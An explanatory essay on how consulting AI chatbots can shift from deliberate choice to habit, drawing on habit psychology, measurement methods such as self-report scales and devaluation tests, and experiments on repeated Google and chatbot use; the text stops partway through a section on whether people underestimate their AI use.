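# Measuring when consulting an AI becomes a habit rather than a decision

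## What it means for consulting an AI to become a habit

Consulting an AI means giving a question or task to a system that replies in ordinary language, such as ChatGPT, and using the reply. People usually begin by deciding when to do this. After months of use, some ask without deciding to and accept the reply without checking it. Psychologists, clinicians and researchers in human–computer interaction have each described parts of this change, often using the same word for different things.

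In January, a hypothetical analyst at a consulting firm answers her own email and turns to a chatbot only when a client's message gives her trouble. When a client writes angrily about a late report, for example, she drafts two openings and dislikes both. She then explains the history to the chatbot, asks how to apologise without offering a refund, and keeps about a third of the reply. By September she pastes every client email into the chatbot as it arrives, before reading it, even one that asks only whether Thursday still suits her. She uses the same prompt each time, "write a polite reply", then glances at the result and sends it.

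In January the analyst decided whether to consult the chatbot, what to ask it, and whether to accept the answer. In September she no longer makes these decisions. Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, separate the first two similarly, as deciding what to delegate to an AI and how to delegate it. Schulz and Speck (2026), in *Conceptualising Reflective Use*, drew on interviews with three experts and a focus group with four more to divide reflection into phases before, during and after use. These phases match the analyst's decisions only loosely, because Schulz and Speck place judging an answer within use and keep the last phase for learning from how things went.

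The analyst's use of AI in January was deliberate, meaning that the analyst consulted it after weighing, however briefly, whether doing so was worthwhile for the task. Thinking "I could do this one myself" for half a second is enough to make the use deliberate.

### Cue and response

A habit is a learned link between a cue and a response, which prompts the response without a fresh decision. The cue may be a situation, a time, a place, a feeling or the action just before. For the analyst, it is a new message from a client. Gardner, Rebar and colleagues (2024), in *What is habit and how can it be used*, prefer to define habit as a process in which a cue automatically triggers an impulse to act because the person has repeatedly done the same thing in the presence of that cue. The two definitions are equivalent for most purposes, but the word "impulse" is a useful reminder that people can resist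 a habit. Someone who habitually checks her phone at every notification will feel the impulse, but may not act on it if she has a stronger intention to leave the phone alone. The analyst could likewise resolve to write her own emails for a week and succeed while still having the habit, and counting her consultations that week would not reveal it.

Habits also vary in strength. Automaticity is the degree to which an action starts or runs without intention, attention or effort. Psychologists usually estimate it with questionnaires.

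Habitual instigation is starting an action automatically, such as opening a chatbot before thinking about the question. Habitual execution is carrying an action out automatically once it has started, such as pasting an answer without reading it. An action can involve one or both. Gardner and colleagues illustrate the difference with a shower. One person decides to take a shower, then soaps and rinses with her mind elsewhere. Another steps into the shower on waking, without having decided to, and washes attentively. In their view, the same learning underlies both, but the distinction matters in practice because instigation affects whether a person acts and execution affects how. Breaking a habit of instigation should mean fewer showers, while changing a habit of execution might mean shorter ones. Phillips and Gardner (2015), in *Habitual exercise instigation (vs. execution) predicts healthy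 adults' exercise frequency*, found something similar for gym sessions, whose separate components could be more or less automatic.

The same split applies to AI. A journalist opens a chatbot automatically whenever her editor sends a query, then checks the answer line by line against her notes. She consults it out of habit, but she doesn't accept its answers out of habit. A landlord who uses a chatbot for all his letters spends a day deciding whether to trust it with a tenancy dispute. He asks it, then pastes the answer into his letter unread, as he does with every other letter. Someone who tracked only how often each of them opened the chatbot would worry about the journalist, even though the landlord is the one who accepts answers without checking them.

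People describe their own use in these terms. One participant in *Generative Confidants* (2026), an interview study of emotional support from AI, said that after six months, picking up the phone and starting a conversation "kind of happens automatically". For *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026) collected written testimony from 290 American chatbot users aged 18 to 25. One asks AI for help immediately, before thinking about the solution, which sounds like habitual instigation. Another hands over whole assignments and barely reads the questions.

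That last remark is hard to classify, because a person can decide not to read. A third participant in the same study expected the coursework to be of no use later and turned to the chatbot "to just get it over with". This may have been careless, but the participant chose to do it for a reason.

Uncritical acceptance also doesn't need months of practice. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) call adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny "cognitive surrender". In three experiments, 1,372 people worked on short reasoning problems that invite a quick wrong answer. Some could choose to consult a chatbot, which the experimenters had secretly set to be right on some problems and wrong on others. In the first experiment, people with the chatbot were 25 percentage points more accurate than people working alone when it was right, and 15 points less accurate when it was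 wrong. The three experiments averaged about seven trials per person, far too few to build a habit around those problems. The design cannot rule out that some participants already had a habit of accepting chatbot answers, but the results can be explained without one.

### What habit is not

Frequent use is easy to mistake for habit. Even Milton and colleagues label participants' accounts "habitual use" when the participants' words are "frequently" and "constantly". A translator who asks an AI about forty sentences a day is using it heavily but not habitually if she looks at each sentence first and decides she wants a second opinion. Someone else may consult a chatbot only once a week but do so by habit, opening it every Sunday evening as soon as he sits down to plan the week's meals, without considering whether he needs it. Gardner and colleagues make the same distinction when they separate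 habitual behaviour from behaviour that is merely long-established.

Trust is an attitude, whereas reliance is the observable use of an AI's output in one's work or decisions. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of research on AI-assisted decisions, Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out that a person may have little trust in a system and still have to rely on it. For example, a nurse may have to use an AI score because the hospital has replaced the old triage form with it. Habit can also outlast trust. The analyst might sincerely tell a colleague that the chatbot gets clients' names wrong while pasting in the next email. Habit can also occur without reliance, as when the journalist opens the chatbot, reads its answer and doesn't use it.

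Relying on an AI is often a form of cognitive offloading, which means using something outside the head, such as a note, a search engine or an AI, to reduce mental work. Offloading can be sensible, as with a shopping list. The term covers both deliberate and habitual offloading.

Over-reliance means accepting AI output that is wrong, or using AI where the person would have done better without it. Raees and Papangelis use the first definition, and *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) uses the second. If the chatbot's reply to the client who asked about Thursday is correct, but runs to three stiff paragraphs where the analyst would have written "yes, see you then", using it is over-reliance only under the second definition. Over-reliance doesn't require a habit, since a lawyer who consults a chatbot for the first time and files a citation it invented is over-relying.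 A bookkeeper who reads no Polish and habitually runs every Polish invoice through a translation system is not over-relying as long as the translations are right.

In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) distinguish over-reliance, a failure of judgment in a particular instance, from "overdependence", a lasting pattern of substituting AI for one's own judgment and learning. They argue that either can arise without the other.

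Dependence here means being unable, or feeling unable, to do a task adequately when the AI is unavailable. The bookkeeper depends on her translator, and would still depend on it if she thought carefully before each invoice. The analyst may not be dependent yet. If the chatbot fails for a day in September and she writes her own emails perfectly well, she has a habit but is not dependent. Some researchers define dependence as a kind of habit. *LLM-D12* (Yankouskaya, Babiker and colleagues, 2025), a questionnaire on dependency on large language models (the systems behind chatbots), describes dependency as "a habitual or automatic form of engagement". Under that description, nobody could test whether habit leads to dependence, because it would do so by definition. The same researchers do insist, reasonably, that dependency need not mean that anything has gone wrong.

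Addiction is a narrower, clinical notion. The usual criteria include withdrawal, loss of control and conflict with the rest of a person's life. In *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed 334 Reddit entries about addictive chatbot use. They found symptoms consistent with the addiction literature and sorted the cases into escapist roleplay, artificial companionship and "epistemic rabbit holes". These accounts are self-selected, so they show that such experiences occur but not how common they are. A man who has promised his wife to stop, and who arranges his evening to get two hours alone with a roleplay character, may well be addicted, but his planning is not automatic. The analyst, by contrast, feels no craving on a day without email. Milton and colleagues warn against treating ordinary use as pathology. Their own data give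 some reason for caution, since the 74 participants who called themselves dependent on AI still disagreed, on average, with the items on existing dependence scales.

### Tacit reliance

None of these terms quite describes what the analyst was doing in September. Researchers have no settled name for it, and "tacit reliance" has no settled definition. A working definition is reliance that the user did not decide on at the time and may not notice or report. *PAUSE* (2026), which presents a self-reflection tool for people who hand mental work to AI, raises a similar concern about offloading in which "substitution is quiet".

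The definition has two parts, undecided and unnoticed. A case counts if the user did not decide to consult the AI, whether or not she noticed, but her noticing affects how anyone could find out. The *Generative Confidants* participant whose conversations start automatically had plainly noticed, so an interviewer could learn of it by asking. Often asking will not be enough. In *Illusory Feelings, Elusive Habits*, the psychologists Asaf Mazar and Wendy Wood examined helping behaviour in 809 adults and everyday coffee drinking in 112 American students. Habit strength predicted what people did at least as well as their inner states did, yet their explanations favoured the inner states. According to *Wake up and smell the habit*, USC Dornsife's account of the work, the coffee drinkers rated tiredness about twice as important as habit, but records taken every two hours for a week showed that the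 two were equally strong influences. If AI use is like coffee drinking in this respect, the analyst will say that she pasted the email in because it was tricky, even when she did it out of habit.

There is also some direct evidence of misjudgment with AI. Kewenig and colleagues cite an analysis of real conversation logs that attributed 11 to 26 per cent of the contributions that shaped the user's goals to the model. They infer that users overestimate their own share.

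The definition is harder to apply when someone follows a rule. Suppose the analyst resolved in January to put every client email to the chatbot, and has kept to that rule. She has stopped weighing each email, so her use is no longer deliberate. But as long as she recalls the rule and applies it, she is making a small decision, so her reliance is not tacit. Gardner and colleagues note that people often form habits on purpose to maintain self-discipline, and that a habit may still match an intention that no longer triggers it. At some point, which she probably could not date to the week, an email's arrival alone starts to prompt the copying. Her reliance is then tacit, even if she would defend it when asked.

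Suppose a tax lawyer reads an AI's summary of a ruling for six seconds and accepts it. Schulz and Speck's focus group held that the knowledge people gain from reflecting on their AI use makes later reflection more intuitive and efficient, so six seconds may be all an expert needs, and reading time alone can't show whether she made a decision. Her acceptance is a decision, however fast and practised, if she would have stopped at a wrong date or a misread clause, because it then still depends on what she sees. If she would have let the error through, she only appeared to check the summary.

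The last case is an employee whose mail program sends every incoming message to an AI and displays a summary above it. She never consults the AI herself, so she has no habit of consulting it. Yet when she answers from the summary, she relies on AI output she did not ask for, and she may not know that an AI wrote it. Tacit reliance can therefore come from a software default, without the user having learned a habit. A worker whose employer demands AI use is in a different situation. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (2026) describes organisations that treat AI use as a baseline expectation, and a practice called "tokenmaxxing", which encourages workers to maximise their use of AI whether or not results improve. That worker's reliance is not tacit, because she knows that she consults the AI constantly and can say why, though her usage log might look just like the analyst's.

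### From repetition to weaker skills

The worry about habitual AI use rests on an argument with three premises:

1. Repetition makes use automatic.
2. Automatic use is less sensitive to whether help is needed.
3. Less sensitive use weakens skill and checking.

Each of the three premises could be true while the others were false, so each needs its own evidence. The argument also requires all three, which makes it less certain than any one of them. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give the whole argument only about a 50% chance.

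The standard view is that repetition makes a behavior automatic, though not every study finds this. Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021), in *Habits and Goals in Human Behavior*, hold that people automatically repeat actions that have often been rewarded in the same context, and a chatbot that produces a usable email in seconds is rewarding. In *(How) Does Affect Influence the Formation of Habits in Exercise?*, a study of people attending an exercise class, frequency of attendance did not significantly predict how automatic attending later became, but positive feeling was associated with later automaticity. Participants attended only seven times on average, which may be too few for a fair test of repetition.

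The complexity of the action also makes a difference. *Some habits are more work than others* compares established behaviours with ones that people had not yet established. The average strength of instigation habits was 3.53 for established simple behaviours and 2.75 for simple behaviours not yet established. For complex behaviours the averages were 2.61 and 2.22, a gap half the size. Pasting an email into a window is a very simple task, but framing a good question about a client's accounts is more complex, so there is less reason to expect it to become automatic.

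A well-known cinema experiment illustrates the claim that automatic use is less sensitive to need. *Habits in Dual Process Models* (2023) reports that people with a habit of eating popcorn at the movies ate as much of it stale as fresh, even though they said they disliked the stale popcorn. This is a devaluation test, which makes an action less worthwhile and checks whether people do it less. A test of an AI habit could use a chatbot whose help had become worse, or an email so easy to write that help was pointless.

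Gardner and colleagues write that persistence of this kind is common among laboratory animals but does not reliably replicate in people in real-world settings, where a strong contrary intention usually prevails over time. Habit predicts behaviour best when people are distracted or tired, so the analyst may be quite sensitive to need at ten in the morning and hardly at all at seven in the evening. Insensitivity to need also does no harm where the help is always worth having, as it may be for the bookkeeper and her Polish invoices.

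The remaining premise makes one claim about skill retention, which is keeping the ability to do a task unaided after a period of doing it with help, and another about human oversight, which is a person's monitoring, checking, approval or stopping of what an AI system does. Kewenig and colleagues summarise large field studies in which students tended to perform better while they had AI and worse once they did not. They also summarise a study of university records that found no significant effect of ChatGPT's arrival on grades. The studies that found harm compare people with and without AI, not habitual users with deliberate ones, and a skill can fade even under deliberate use. A programmer who correctly decides each time that the AI will write a function faster gets no more practice than one who hands every function over without thinking. To show that habit itself does damage, a researcher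 would have to compare people who use AI equally often for the same tasks, some by decision and some by habit.

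## How psychologists measure habits

To compare habitual users of AI with deliberate ones, researchers first need a way to tell them apart. Psychologists have faced the same problem when studying snacking, commuting and gym visits, and when studying rats that press levers for food. In some studies they ask people what an action feels like, and in others they look for behaviour that would make little sense if the person were still deciding.

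### Asking people

Researchers who study diet and exercise most often measure habits with the Self-Report Habit Index, which Bas Verplanken and Sheina Orbell published in 2003. Each of its twelve items completes a sentence that begins "Behaviour X is something". Some endings concern automaticity ("I do without thinking"), others frequency ("I do frequently"), and one concerns identity ("that's typically 'me'").

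The frequency items inflate the link between habit and behaviour, since people who do something often will agree that they do it often. A translator who consults an AI about forty sentences a day but thinks about each one first would also score high on these items.

Gardner, Abraham and colleagues (2012) wanted a scale that measured only automaticity. In *Towards parsimony in habit measurement*, they asked seven psychologists which of the twelve items in the Self-Report Habit Index matched the definition of automaticity, and how sure they were. The four clearest items became the Self-Report Behavioural Automaticity Index. People rate how far they agree that they do something automatically, do it without thinking, do it without having to consciously remember, and start doing it before they notice.

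When Gardner and colleagues reanalysed earlier data, the short scale correlated at 0.92 with the full index. Its correlation with behaviour was slightly lower than the full index's, at 0.41 against 0.47. They argue that the full index's extra correlation came from its frequency and identity items and had little to do with habit. That is plausible, but a scale that measured habit less well would also correlate less with behaviour.

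One objection to habit questionnaires is that people may not accurately report what they do without attention. *Creatures of habit* reports Sniehotta and Presseau's argument that people who rate their own habits are probably inferring them from their consequences, which they don't always notice. For example, a man who finds an empty biscuit packet beside him may conclude that he snacks automatically, even though he didn't observe himself doing it. In *Reflecting on non-reflective action*, Gardner and Tang (2013) had 20 students think aloud while they filled in habit questionnaires, and found problems in 10% of the responses. Some students lacked confidence in reporting automaticity, and some struggled to recall the behaviour or its cues.

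Gardner and colleagues reply that people don't have to watch a habit as it happens, because they can realise afterwards that they acted without thinking. The analyst, for instance, might notice at lunch that she can't remember deciding to paste in any of the morning's emails. This answers the objection only for episodes that people remember. The scale's ability to predict behaviour doesn't resolve the objection, because an inference from empty biscuit packets would predict behaviour too. The same researchers said that the scale still needed checking against laboratory measures.

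The item "Using a chatbot is something I do automatically" doesn't specify a cue or separate opening the chatbot from accepting its answer. Researchers can add a cue to the item, as Gardner and colleagues did with drinking alcohol "with my evening meal". Even then, the four items would probably not distinguish a habit from a specific plan ("if the phone rings, I'll close the door"), which a person may carry out automatically the first time.

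### How automaticity grows

A four-item scale is short enough for people to answer every day. Phillippa Lally and colleagues used self-reports to follow people who were trying to make a habit of healthy eating, drinking water or exercising. Automaticity rose quickly at first, then levelled off. A simple formula describes this shape:

A(n) = Amax − (Amax − A0)e^(−kn)

Here A(n) is automaticity after n days of daily repetition, A0 is its starting value, Amax is the maximum it approaches, and k determines how fast it rises. Each day closes the same fraction of the remaining gap to Amax, so the daily gains shrink over time.

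Suppose someone's score starts at 2 on a seven-point scale and rises toward a ceiling of 6, with k = 0.04 per day. Each day it rises by about 4% of the remaining distance to the ceiling. The score reaches 3.3 after 10 days, 4.2 after 20 and 5.2 after 40. Half of the 4-point gain takes about 17 days, and 95% takes about 75 days, because e^(−0.04n) falls to 0.05 when n = ln(20)/0.04.

These figures depend on the threshold researchers choose. According to *The temporal trajectories of habit decay in daily life* (Edgren, Baretta and Inauen, 2024), studies of habit formation have used 95% of the ceiling itself, which is 5.7 in this example, and she reaches that after 65 days. The 75-day figure also doesn't measure how strong the habit becomes. Someone with the same k and a ceiling of 3 would also complete 95% of their own gain in 75 days, but would end up with a weak habit.

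Individuals fit the curve less neatly, and Edgren and colleagues note that no single model suits everyone. In their own study of 194 people trying to weaken an unhealthy habit, the decline took between 1 and 65 days to level off in the cases where they could estimate it.

*Time to Form a Habit* (Singh, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 20 studies of health habits with 2,601 participants. Its meta-analysis found that habit scores rose during the programmes, but only four studies reported how long a habit took to form, and these were too few and too varied to pool. The reported medians were 59 and 66 days. The paper highlights means of 106 days for stretching in the morning and 154 for stretching in the evening, while people in another study recalled taking 91 days on average. Individual times ranged from 4 to 335 days, although Edgren and colleagues point out that the longest estimates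 come from extending the fitted curve past the observation period. In the study with the 59-day median, only 23% of participants reached the threshold for a habit.

We can't use these studies to determine when the analyst stopped deciding to consult the AI. The participants were trying to form a habit, usually by doing something once a day. The analyst wasn't trying to form one, and she may paste in twenty emails before lunch. Studies of daily repetition can't show whether twenty repetitions in one morning strengthen a habit as much as one repetition on each of twenty mornings.

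### Stable contexts and complex actions

If a cue sets off a habit, repeating an action in the same setting should make it more automatic. Researchers have therefore long measured habits by multiplying how often people do something by how stable the context is. This is easy to calculate and doesn't require people to judge how automatic their behavior is. But a pharmacist who queries an AI at the same counter every day would score very high even if they thought carefully each time.

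Stojanovic, Grund and Fries (2022), in *Context Stability in Habit Building Increases Automaticity and Goal Attainment*, tested whether a stable context makes a new habit more automatic. For six weeks, 95 university students tried to build a new study habit. One group kept to the same place and time of day, while the other had to keep changing both. Automaticity averaged 4.41 out of 10 in the stable group and 3.75 in the changing group. That difference is small enough to be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't establish the title's claim that context stability increases automaticity.

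Within the stable group, however, students rated their studying as more automatic on days when the setting was closer to normal. The changing group showed no such pattern. Stojanovic and colleagues suggest that context begins to matter only once it is fairly stable. They also acknowledge that having to keep finding new places and times forced students to plan, which may have changed how they approached the task. In a diary study of eating, *Effects of behavioral performance, intrinsic reward value, and context stability*, context stability predicted habit strength on the same day but not on the next. Perhaps a familiar setting also makes studying feel more automatic that day without strengthening the habit for the next day.

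McCloskey and Johnson (2019), in *Habits, Quick and Easy*, surveyed 459 people in the United States about 25 behaviours. Actions that people saw as complex (difficult, slow or in need of planning) were less automatic overall, but a stable context was more strongly associated with automaticity for complex actions than for simple ones. They had predicted this because a simple action can become linked to many cues. Someone may check her phone while making coffee, in the bathroom and at lunch, but go jogging only when she gets home from work.

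Opening a chatbot is closer to checking a phone than to jogging, so a person who does it everywhere may still have a habit. A complex behavior can also be automatic. On scales from 0 to 100, participants rated using information technology at 58 for complexity and 74 for automaticity. They rated phone checking at 33 for complexity and 76 for automaticity, and exercise at 66 and 41. These ratings came from a single survey, so they don't establish whether stability produced automaticity or the reverse.

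### Predicting behaviour from context

A more recent approach infers habits from records of behaviour instead of questionnaires. *What can machine learning teach us about habit formation?* (Buyalskaya et al., 2023) analysed more than 12 million observations of gym attendance and more than 40 million of handwashing in hospitals. For each person, the researchers identified the features of the context that best predicted behaviour, then tracked how predictable the person became over time. They counted a habit as formed when predictability levelled off at a high value, which typically took months for gym attendance and weeks for handwashing.

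The features that help predict behavior differ from person to person. Caltech's *no magic number for time it takes to form habits* reports that 69% of gymgoers were more likely to go on the same days of the week. The handwashing data came from electronic badges that were new to the hospitals. Some staff may already have had the habit, so the researchers assumed that the badges disrupted it and staff had to rebuild it. If that assumption is wrong, the weeks measured for handwashing habits to form partly reflect the time staff took to get used to being watched.

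Predictability is also a poor guide to whether someone is still deciding. A father who goes to the gym every Tuesday because his mother can babysit then is highly predictable, but he may still be deciding to go each week. In her thesis, Buyalskaya (2021) describes predictable, context-sensitive behaviours only as "candidates for being habitual".

In the 2023 study, the more predictable gymgoers also responded less to a programme designed to increase attendance, which is what the researchers would expect of a habit that had become insensitive to rewards. But the father would not respond much either if Tuesday were his only free evening. Good prediction doesn't show that a habit is responsible. In *Theory-based habit modeling for enhancing behavior prediction in behavior change support systems*, a model that calculated habit strength predicted the next day's toothbrushing no better than simple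 summaries of past brushing.

### Making the reward worthless

Experimenters can remove the reason for acting, which observers of gym records can't do. Adams and Dickinson developed the standard devaluation test with rats. A hungry rat first learns to press a lever for food pellets. The experimenters then make the pellets unattractive, either by letting the rat eat its fill or by pairing the food with a drug that causes nausea. Finally, they return the rat to the lever and count its presses.

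The experimenters give no pellets during this last stage, because a rat that tasted them could learn afresh that pressing was pointless, and the test would then measure new learning. Without pellets, a rat that presses to get them should press less, but a rat should keep pressing if the box and lever have come to trigger the action. Rats press less after moderate training but keep pressing after extensive training.

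Researchers have found it much harder to produce habits in people through longer training. When de Wit, Kindt and colleagues reported five experiments in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (2018), only one published study had shown that extra training made people less sensitive to devaluation, and none of the five experiments showed this. In one, students pressed foot pedals to avoid electric shocks to their wrists. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told the students that it would receive no more shocks. Students who had practised 33 times with each signal were no more likely to keep pressing for that wrist than students who had practised twice.

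Two of the five experiments repeated the earlier successful study, in which people pressed keys for snacks. In the second, participants trained for either one day or three, averaging about 2,100 and 11,400 presses respectively. They then ate as much as they wanted of one snack. Afterward, both groups pressed less for that snack, by similar amounts. The three-day group agreed more strongly that they had pressed "without having to consciously remember to", but the two groups' overall automaticity scores did not clearly differ.

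De Wit and colleagues don't conclude that people lack habits. The training may have been too short, since Lally's volunteers typically needed about two months to form a habit. A deeper problem is that the test result depends on both the learned response and the person's deliberate control over it. Someone who keeps pressing may have a strong habit or weak control, while someone who stops may have a strong habit but be able to override it. Overriding it is fairly easy in a quiet laboratory just after an experimenter has explained that the reward is worthless.

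*The evaluation of devaluation* warns that researchers may also make the opposite error, mistaking purposeful actions for habits, if the procedure fails to make the reward unattractive. A person who is full but would still like popcorn later has a reason to keep pressing.

Later experiments have had more success. In *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans*, people played a game on their phones in daily life, and those who trained for longer became less sensitive to devaluation. Yet the more engaged players, who got more practice and more rewards, were more likely to stay purposeful. Heavy use of a chatbot may therefore be a poor sign of habit, even among people who have used it for the same length of time. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* presents a task that produces inflexible responses within about an hour, but the researchers had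 to exclude roughly half the participants from one version and 30% from another, and they have not yet shown that the task tracks habits in everyday life.

In the cinema popcorn experiment, still the most lifelike example, habit strength predicted how much stale popcorn people ate in the cinema, but not in a meeting room. A devaluation test that takes people away from their usual cue could therefore miss a habit they have.

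### Leaving no time to decide

If deliberate control hides habits, one way to reveal them is to give people too little time to deliberate. *Interaction between habits as action sequences and goal-directed behavior under time pressure* describes a 2019 experiment by Hardwick and colleagues that did this. Participants learned which of four keys to press for each of four images. One group practised for about 40 trials, and the other for 4,000 trials over four days. The experimenters then swapped the correct keys for two of the images, and both groups learned the new rule.

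In the test, participants had to respond in time with the last of four evenly spaced tones. The image appeared at an unpredictable moment before that tone, so the experimenters controlled how long people had to prepare. With little time, the heavily trained group pressed the old key more often than the other group. With more than 600 milliseconds to prepare, the groups did not differ. Evidently people still had the old response but suppressed it when they had time.

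In *Does time pressure reveal habits?*, Rafei, Suddell and colleagues (2026) tested whether rushing people would also make habits show up in the devaluation test. They trained two groups for six days, then gave one a devaluation test and the other a swapped-key test, with between 0.2 and 1.4 seconds to prepare. In the swapped-key test, old responses were most common when people had the least time, and 28 percentage points less common when they had the most. In the devaluation test, presses for the unwanted reward rose slightly with extra time, partly because two participants did the opposite of what they were told. Once the researchers allowed for people's tendency to press less often when rushed, they found a small effect in the expected direction.

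Participants also forgot which signal led to which reward. Their accuracy on a short quiz fell from 93% in the first session to 79% in the last. When the two contrary participants were excluded, those who remembered less also distinguished less between wanted and unwanted rewards. Some people who appear to act from habit may therefore not know what their action now achieves.

Forced-speed tests detect responses that take a fraction of a second. Clicking "accept" on an AI's suggestion may be that fast, but opening a chatbot, pasting in an email and waiting for a reply leaves plenty of time to reconsider, so laboratory results may not apply to chatbot use.

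### When intentions stop predicting behaviour

When people decide what to do, they should mostly do what they intend. As a habit strengthens, the cue increasingly triggers the behaviour, so intentions should predict it less well. Gardner and colleagues found this among 105 people who were asked about driving to campus. A difference of one standard deviation in intention went with a difference of 0.69 standard deviations in driving when the habit was weak, but only 0.12 when it was strong.

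The pattern does not always hold, however. The same researchers did not find it for unhealthy snacking, even though participants rated their intention to avoid what they habitually did. In a binge-drinking study they reanalysed, intentions tended to predict behaviour better when habits were stronger.

Zhang, Adriaanse and colleagues (2022), in *Habit formation of preventive behaviours during the COVID-19 pandemic*, surveyed 800 Dutch adults every week for 20 weeks. In the later part of the study, intentions were a weaker predictor of physical distancing among people with strong habits, both in supermarkets and with guests at home. They found no such effect for handwashing. Their version of the automaticity scale included the item "something I do very often", so it partly measured frequency.

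A weak link between intention and behaviour can have causes other than habit. If nearly everyone intends to wash their hands, intention can't explain why some people do it more than others. And if an employer requires staff to use an AI, their intentions will predict little about how much they use it, even if they think carefully about each request.

### Translating the measures to AI

Each of these measures has a counterpart for AI consultation. The "untried" labels in the table are provisional judgements made without a systematic search.

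| Measure | What to observe in AI consultation | Tried on AI users? |
|---|---|---|
| Automaticity questionnaire | Agreement that "opening a chatbot when a client emails" is something the person does without thinking | Tried only with related questionnaires |
| Growth curve | Daily automaticity ratings that rise and level off after someone starts using a chatbot | Untried |
| Context stability | Consultations that keep following the same time, place or preceding action | Untried |
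| Prediction from context | How accurately a person's past logs predict whether she will consult the AI in a given situation | Untried |
| Devaluation | Consultations that continue at the same rate when the AI's help has become worse or unnecessary | Untried |
| Forced speed | Rushed users who accept a type of suggestion that they have just learned to reject | Untried |
| Weaker prediction by intention | Plans to use or avoid AI that predict actual use less well among people with high automaticity scores | Untried |

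## Web search and AI: how one consultation makes the next more likely

A habit usually takes weeks to form, but a single consultation can make a person more likely to consult again a few minutes later. Psychologists reported this effect for Google in 2016, and a 2026 experiment found something similar with a chatbot. It looks like the beginning of a habit, though there are other possible explanations.

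### Hard questions, then easy ones

Benjamin Storm, Sean Stone and Aaron Benjamin ran three experiments, described in an abstract in Neuroscience News' *Cognitive Offloading*. One group had to answer difficult trivia questions from memory, and the other had to answer them using Google. Everyone then answered a new set of easier questions and could choose whether to use Google. UC Santa Cruz's *Study finds that the more you Google, the more likely you are* gives "Who was the king of England during the American Revolution" as an example of a hard question and "What is a baby goat called?" as an example of an easy one.

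People who had started with Google were significantly more likely to use it for the easy questions. According to Cision's *How the Internet is increasingly taking over human memory*, they also spent less time consulting their memory before they searched, and 30% didn't try to answer even one easy question from memory. Some people would presumably look everything up however the session began, so only the difference between the groups, not the 30% alone, can show the effect of the earlier searching.

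In one version, the researchers made searching inconvenient by requiring participants to get up from a sofa and use an old, slow iPod Touch. Participants who had searched earlier still searched more.

The experiments suggest two signs to look for in AI use, both of which a researcher could measure without asking the person anything. The person starts consulting the AI on questions she could easily answer, and she spends less time trying before she asks. The analyst who pastes her clients' emails into a chatbot would show the first sign by asking for help with the email about Thursday, and the second by pasting emails in sooner after they arrive.

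Neither sign proves that she has stopped deciding. Participants were more accurate when they searched, so anyone who wanted to answer correctly had a reason to look up even easy questions. And someone who decides at the outset to google everything has no reason to try remembering first. Storm (2019) notes in a later commentary, *Thoughts on the Digital Expansion of the Mind*, that people often choose not to use the internet even when it would probably help them, so some of the extra searching may have been an improvement.

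Storm also told Digital Trends (*Study suggests the internet is impacting our ability to solve problems*) that the Google users scored lower on Need for Cognition, a questionnaire about how much people like difficult thinking. A few minutes of searching is unlikely to change a lasting trait, so perhaps the Google users were just less in the mood to think.

### The same test with a chatbot

Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, ran three studies of simple tasks with 2,691 participants in total. One of the three, with 592 American adults, closely resembles the Google experiments. The researchers assigned people at random to five conditions:

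- two harder tasks with a chatbot
- two easy tasks with a chatbot
- two harder tasks alone
- two easy tasks alone
- no tasks, only a personality questionnaire

Everyone then did two easy tasks, such as naming an Olympic medallist, and could use a chatbot if they wanted. Even the harder tasks took less than five minutes.

People who had begun with the chatbot used it on 44.5% of the later tasks, compared with 27.7% for people who had begun alone. Comparison with the questionnaire group shows that this difference arose because using AI encouraged more use, not because working alone discouraged it. Both chatbot groups used AI more than the questionnaire group did, while neither of the groups that worked alone used it less. This gives little support to the idea that starting the day with some unaided work would make staff consult AI less, although participants did only two short tasks alone,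 which is a weak test of that idea.

The closest match to the Google experiments is the comparison between people who did harder tasks with the chatbot and people who did them alone. The difference was in the expected direction but was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.12). The effect was clearest among people who had used the chatbot for easy tasks.

Yu and colleagues warn of a feedback loop in which use leads to more use. An effect of this size would not run away, however. Suppose a person has a 44.5% chance of consulting AI after a task she did with AI, and a 27.7% chance after a task she did alone. If p is the share of tasks on which she consults AI in the long run, then

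p = 0.445p + 0.277(1 − p)

which gives p = 0.33. She would settle at consulting AI on a third of her tasks, not all of them. The calculation assumes that only the last task matters. If the effect accumulated over dozens of consultations, she could end up much higher, but the experiment stopped after two optional tasks and cannot show whether it does.

### What the chatbot saved

Whether the extra use was wasteful depends on what people got from it. In another of the three studies, Yu and colleagues randomly assigned 1,001 people to do tasks alone or with a chatbot that they had to prompt at least once. A separate sample, asked to predict how long the tasks would take, expected AI to save an average of 55.7 seconds per task. It saved 7.5 seconds, a saving that could have been due to chance.

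On the easy tasks, people using the chatbot took 70.2 seconds and people working alone took 60.2. Using AI added about 35 seconds when the question was what colour white and black make when mixed, but saved about 89 seconds on a five-sentence product review. Writing the prompt took up more than half of the time people spent with the chatbot, so a faster model would have helped only a little, while an AI built into the page that needed no prompt might have helped a lot.

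The paper's claim that AI often saves no meaningful time or effort on such tasks is fair for time, but the randomised comparison found a clear saving in effort. People rated their effort at 1.76 on a seven-point scale with AI and 2.35 without it, and AI reduced effort on 17 of the 24 tasks. Yu and colleagues did find slightly higher effort among AI users in the two studies that let participants choose whether to use it. But people who found a task hard may have been the ones who asked for help, so those results don't show that AI increased effort.

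A tired person might sensibly spend an extra ten seconds to avoid thinking. Her use would look wasteful to someone measuring only speed, but she could still be deciding each time.

### Whose use did people underestimate?

One of the paper's headings, "People do not realize how much they use AI on simple tasks", is a stronger claim than the study behind it supports. If it were right, it would be direct evidence that people rely on AI without noticing.

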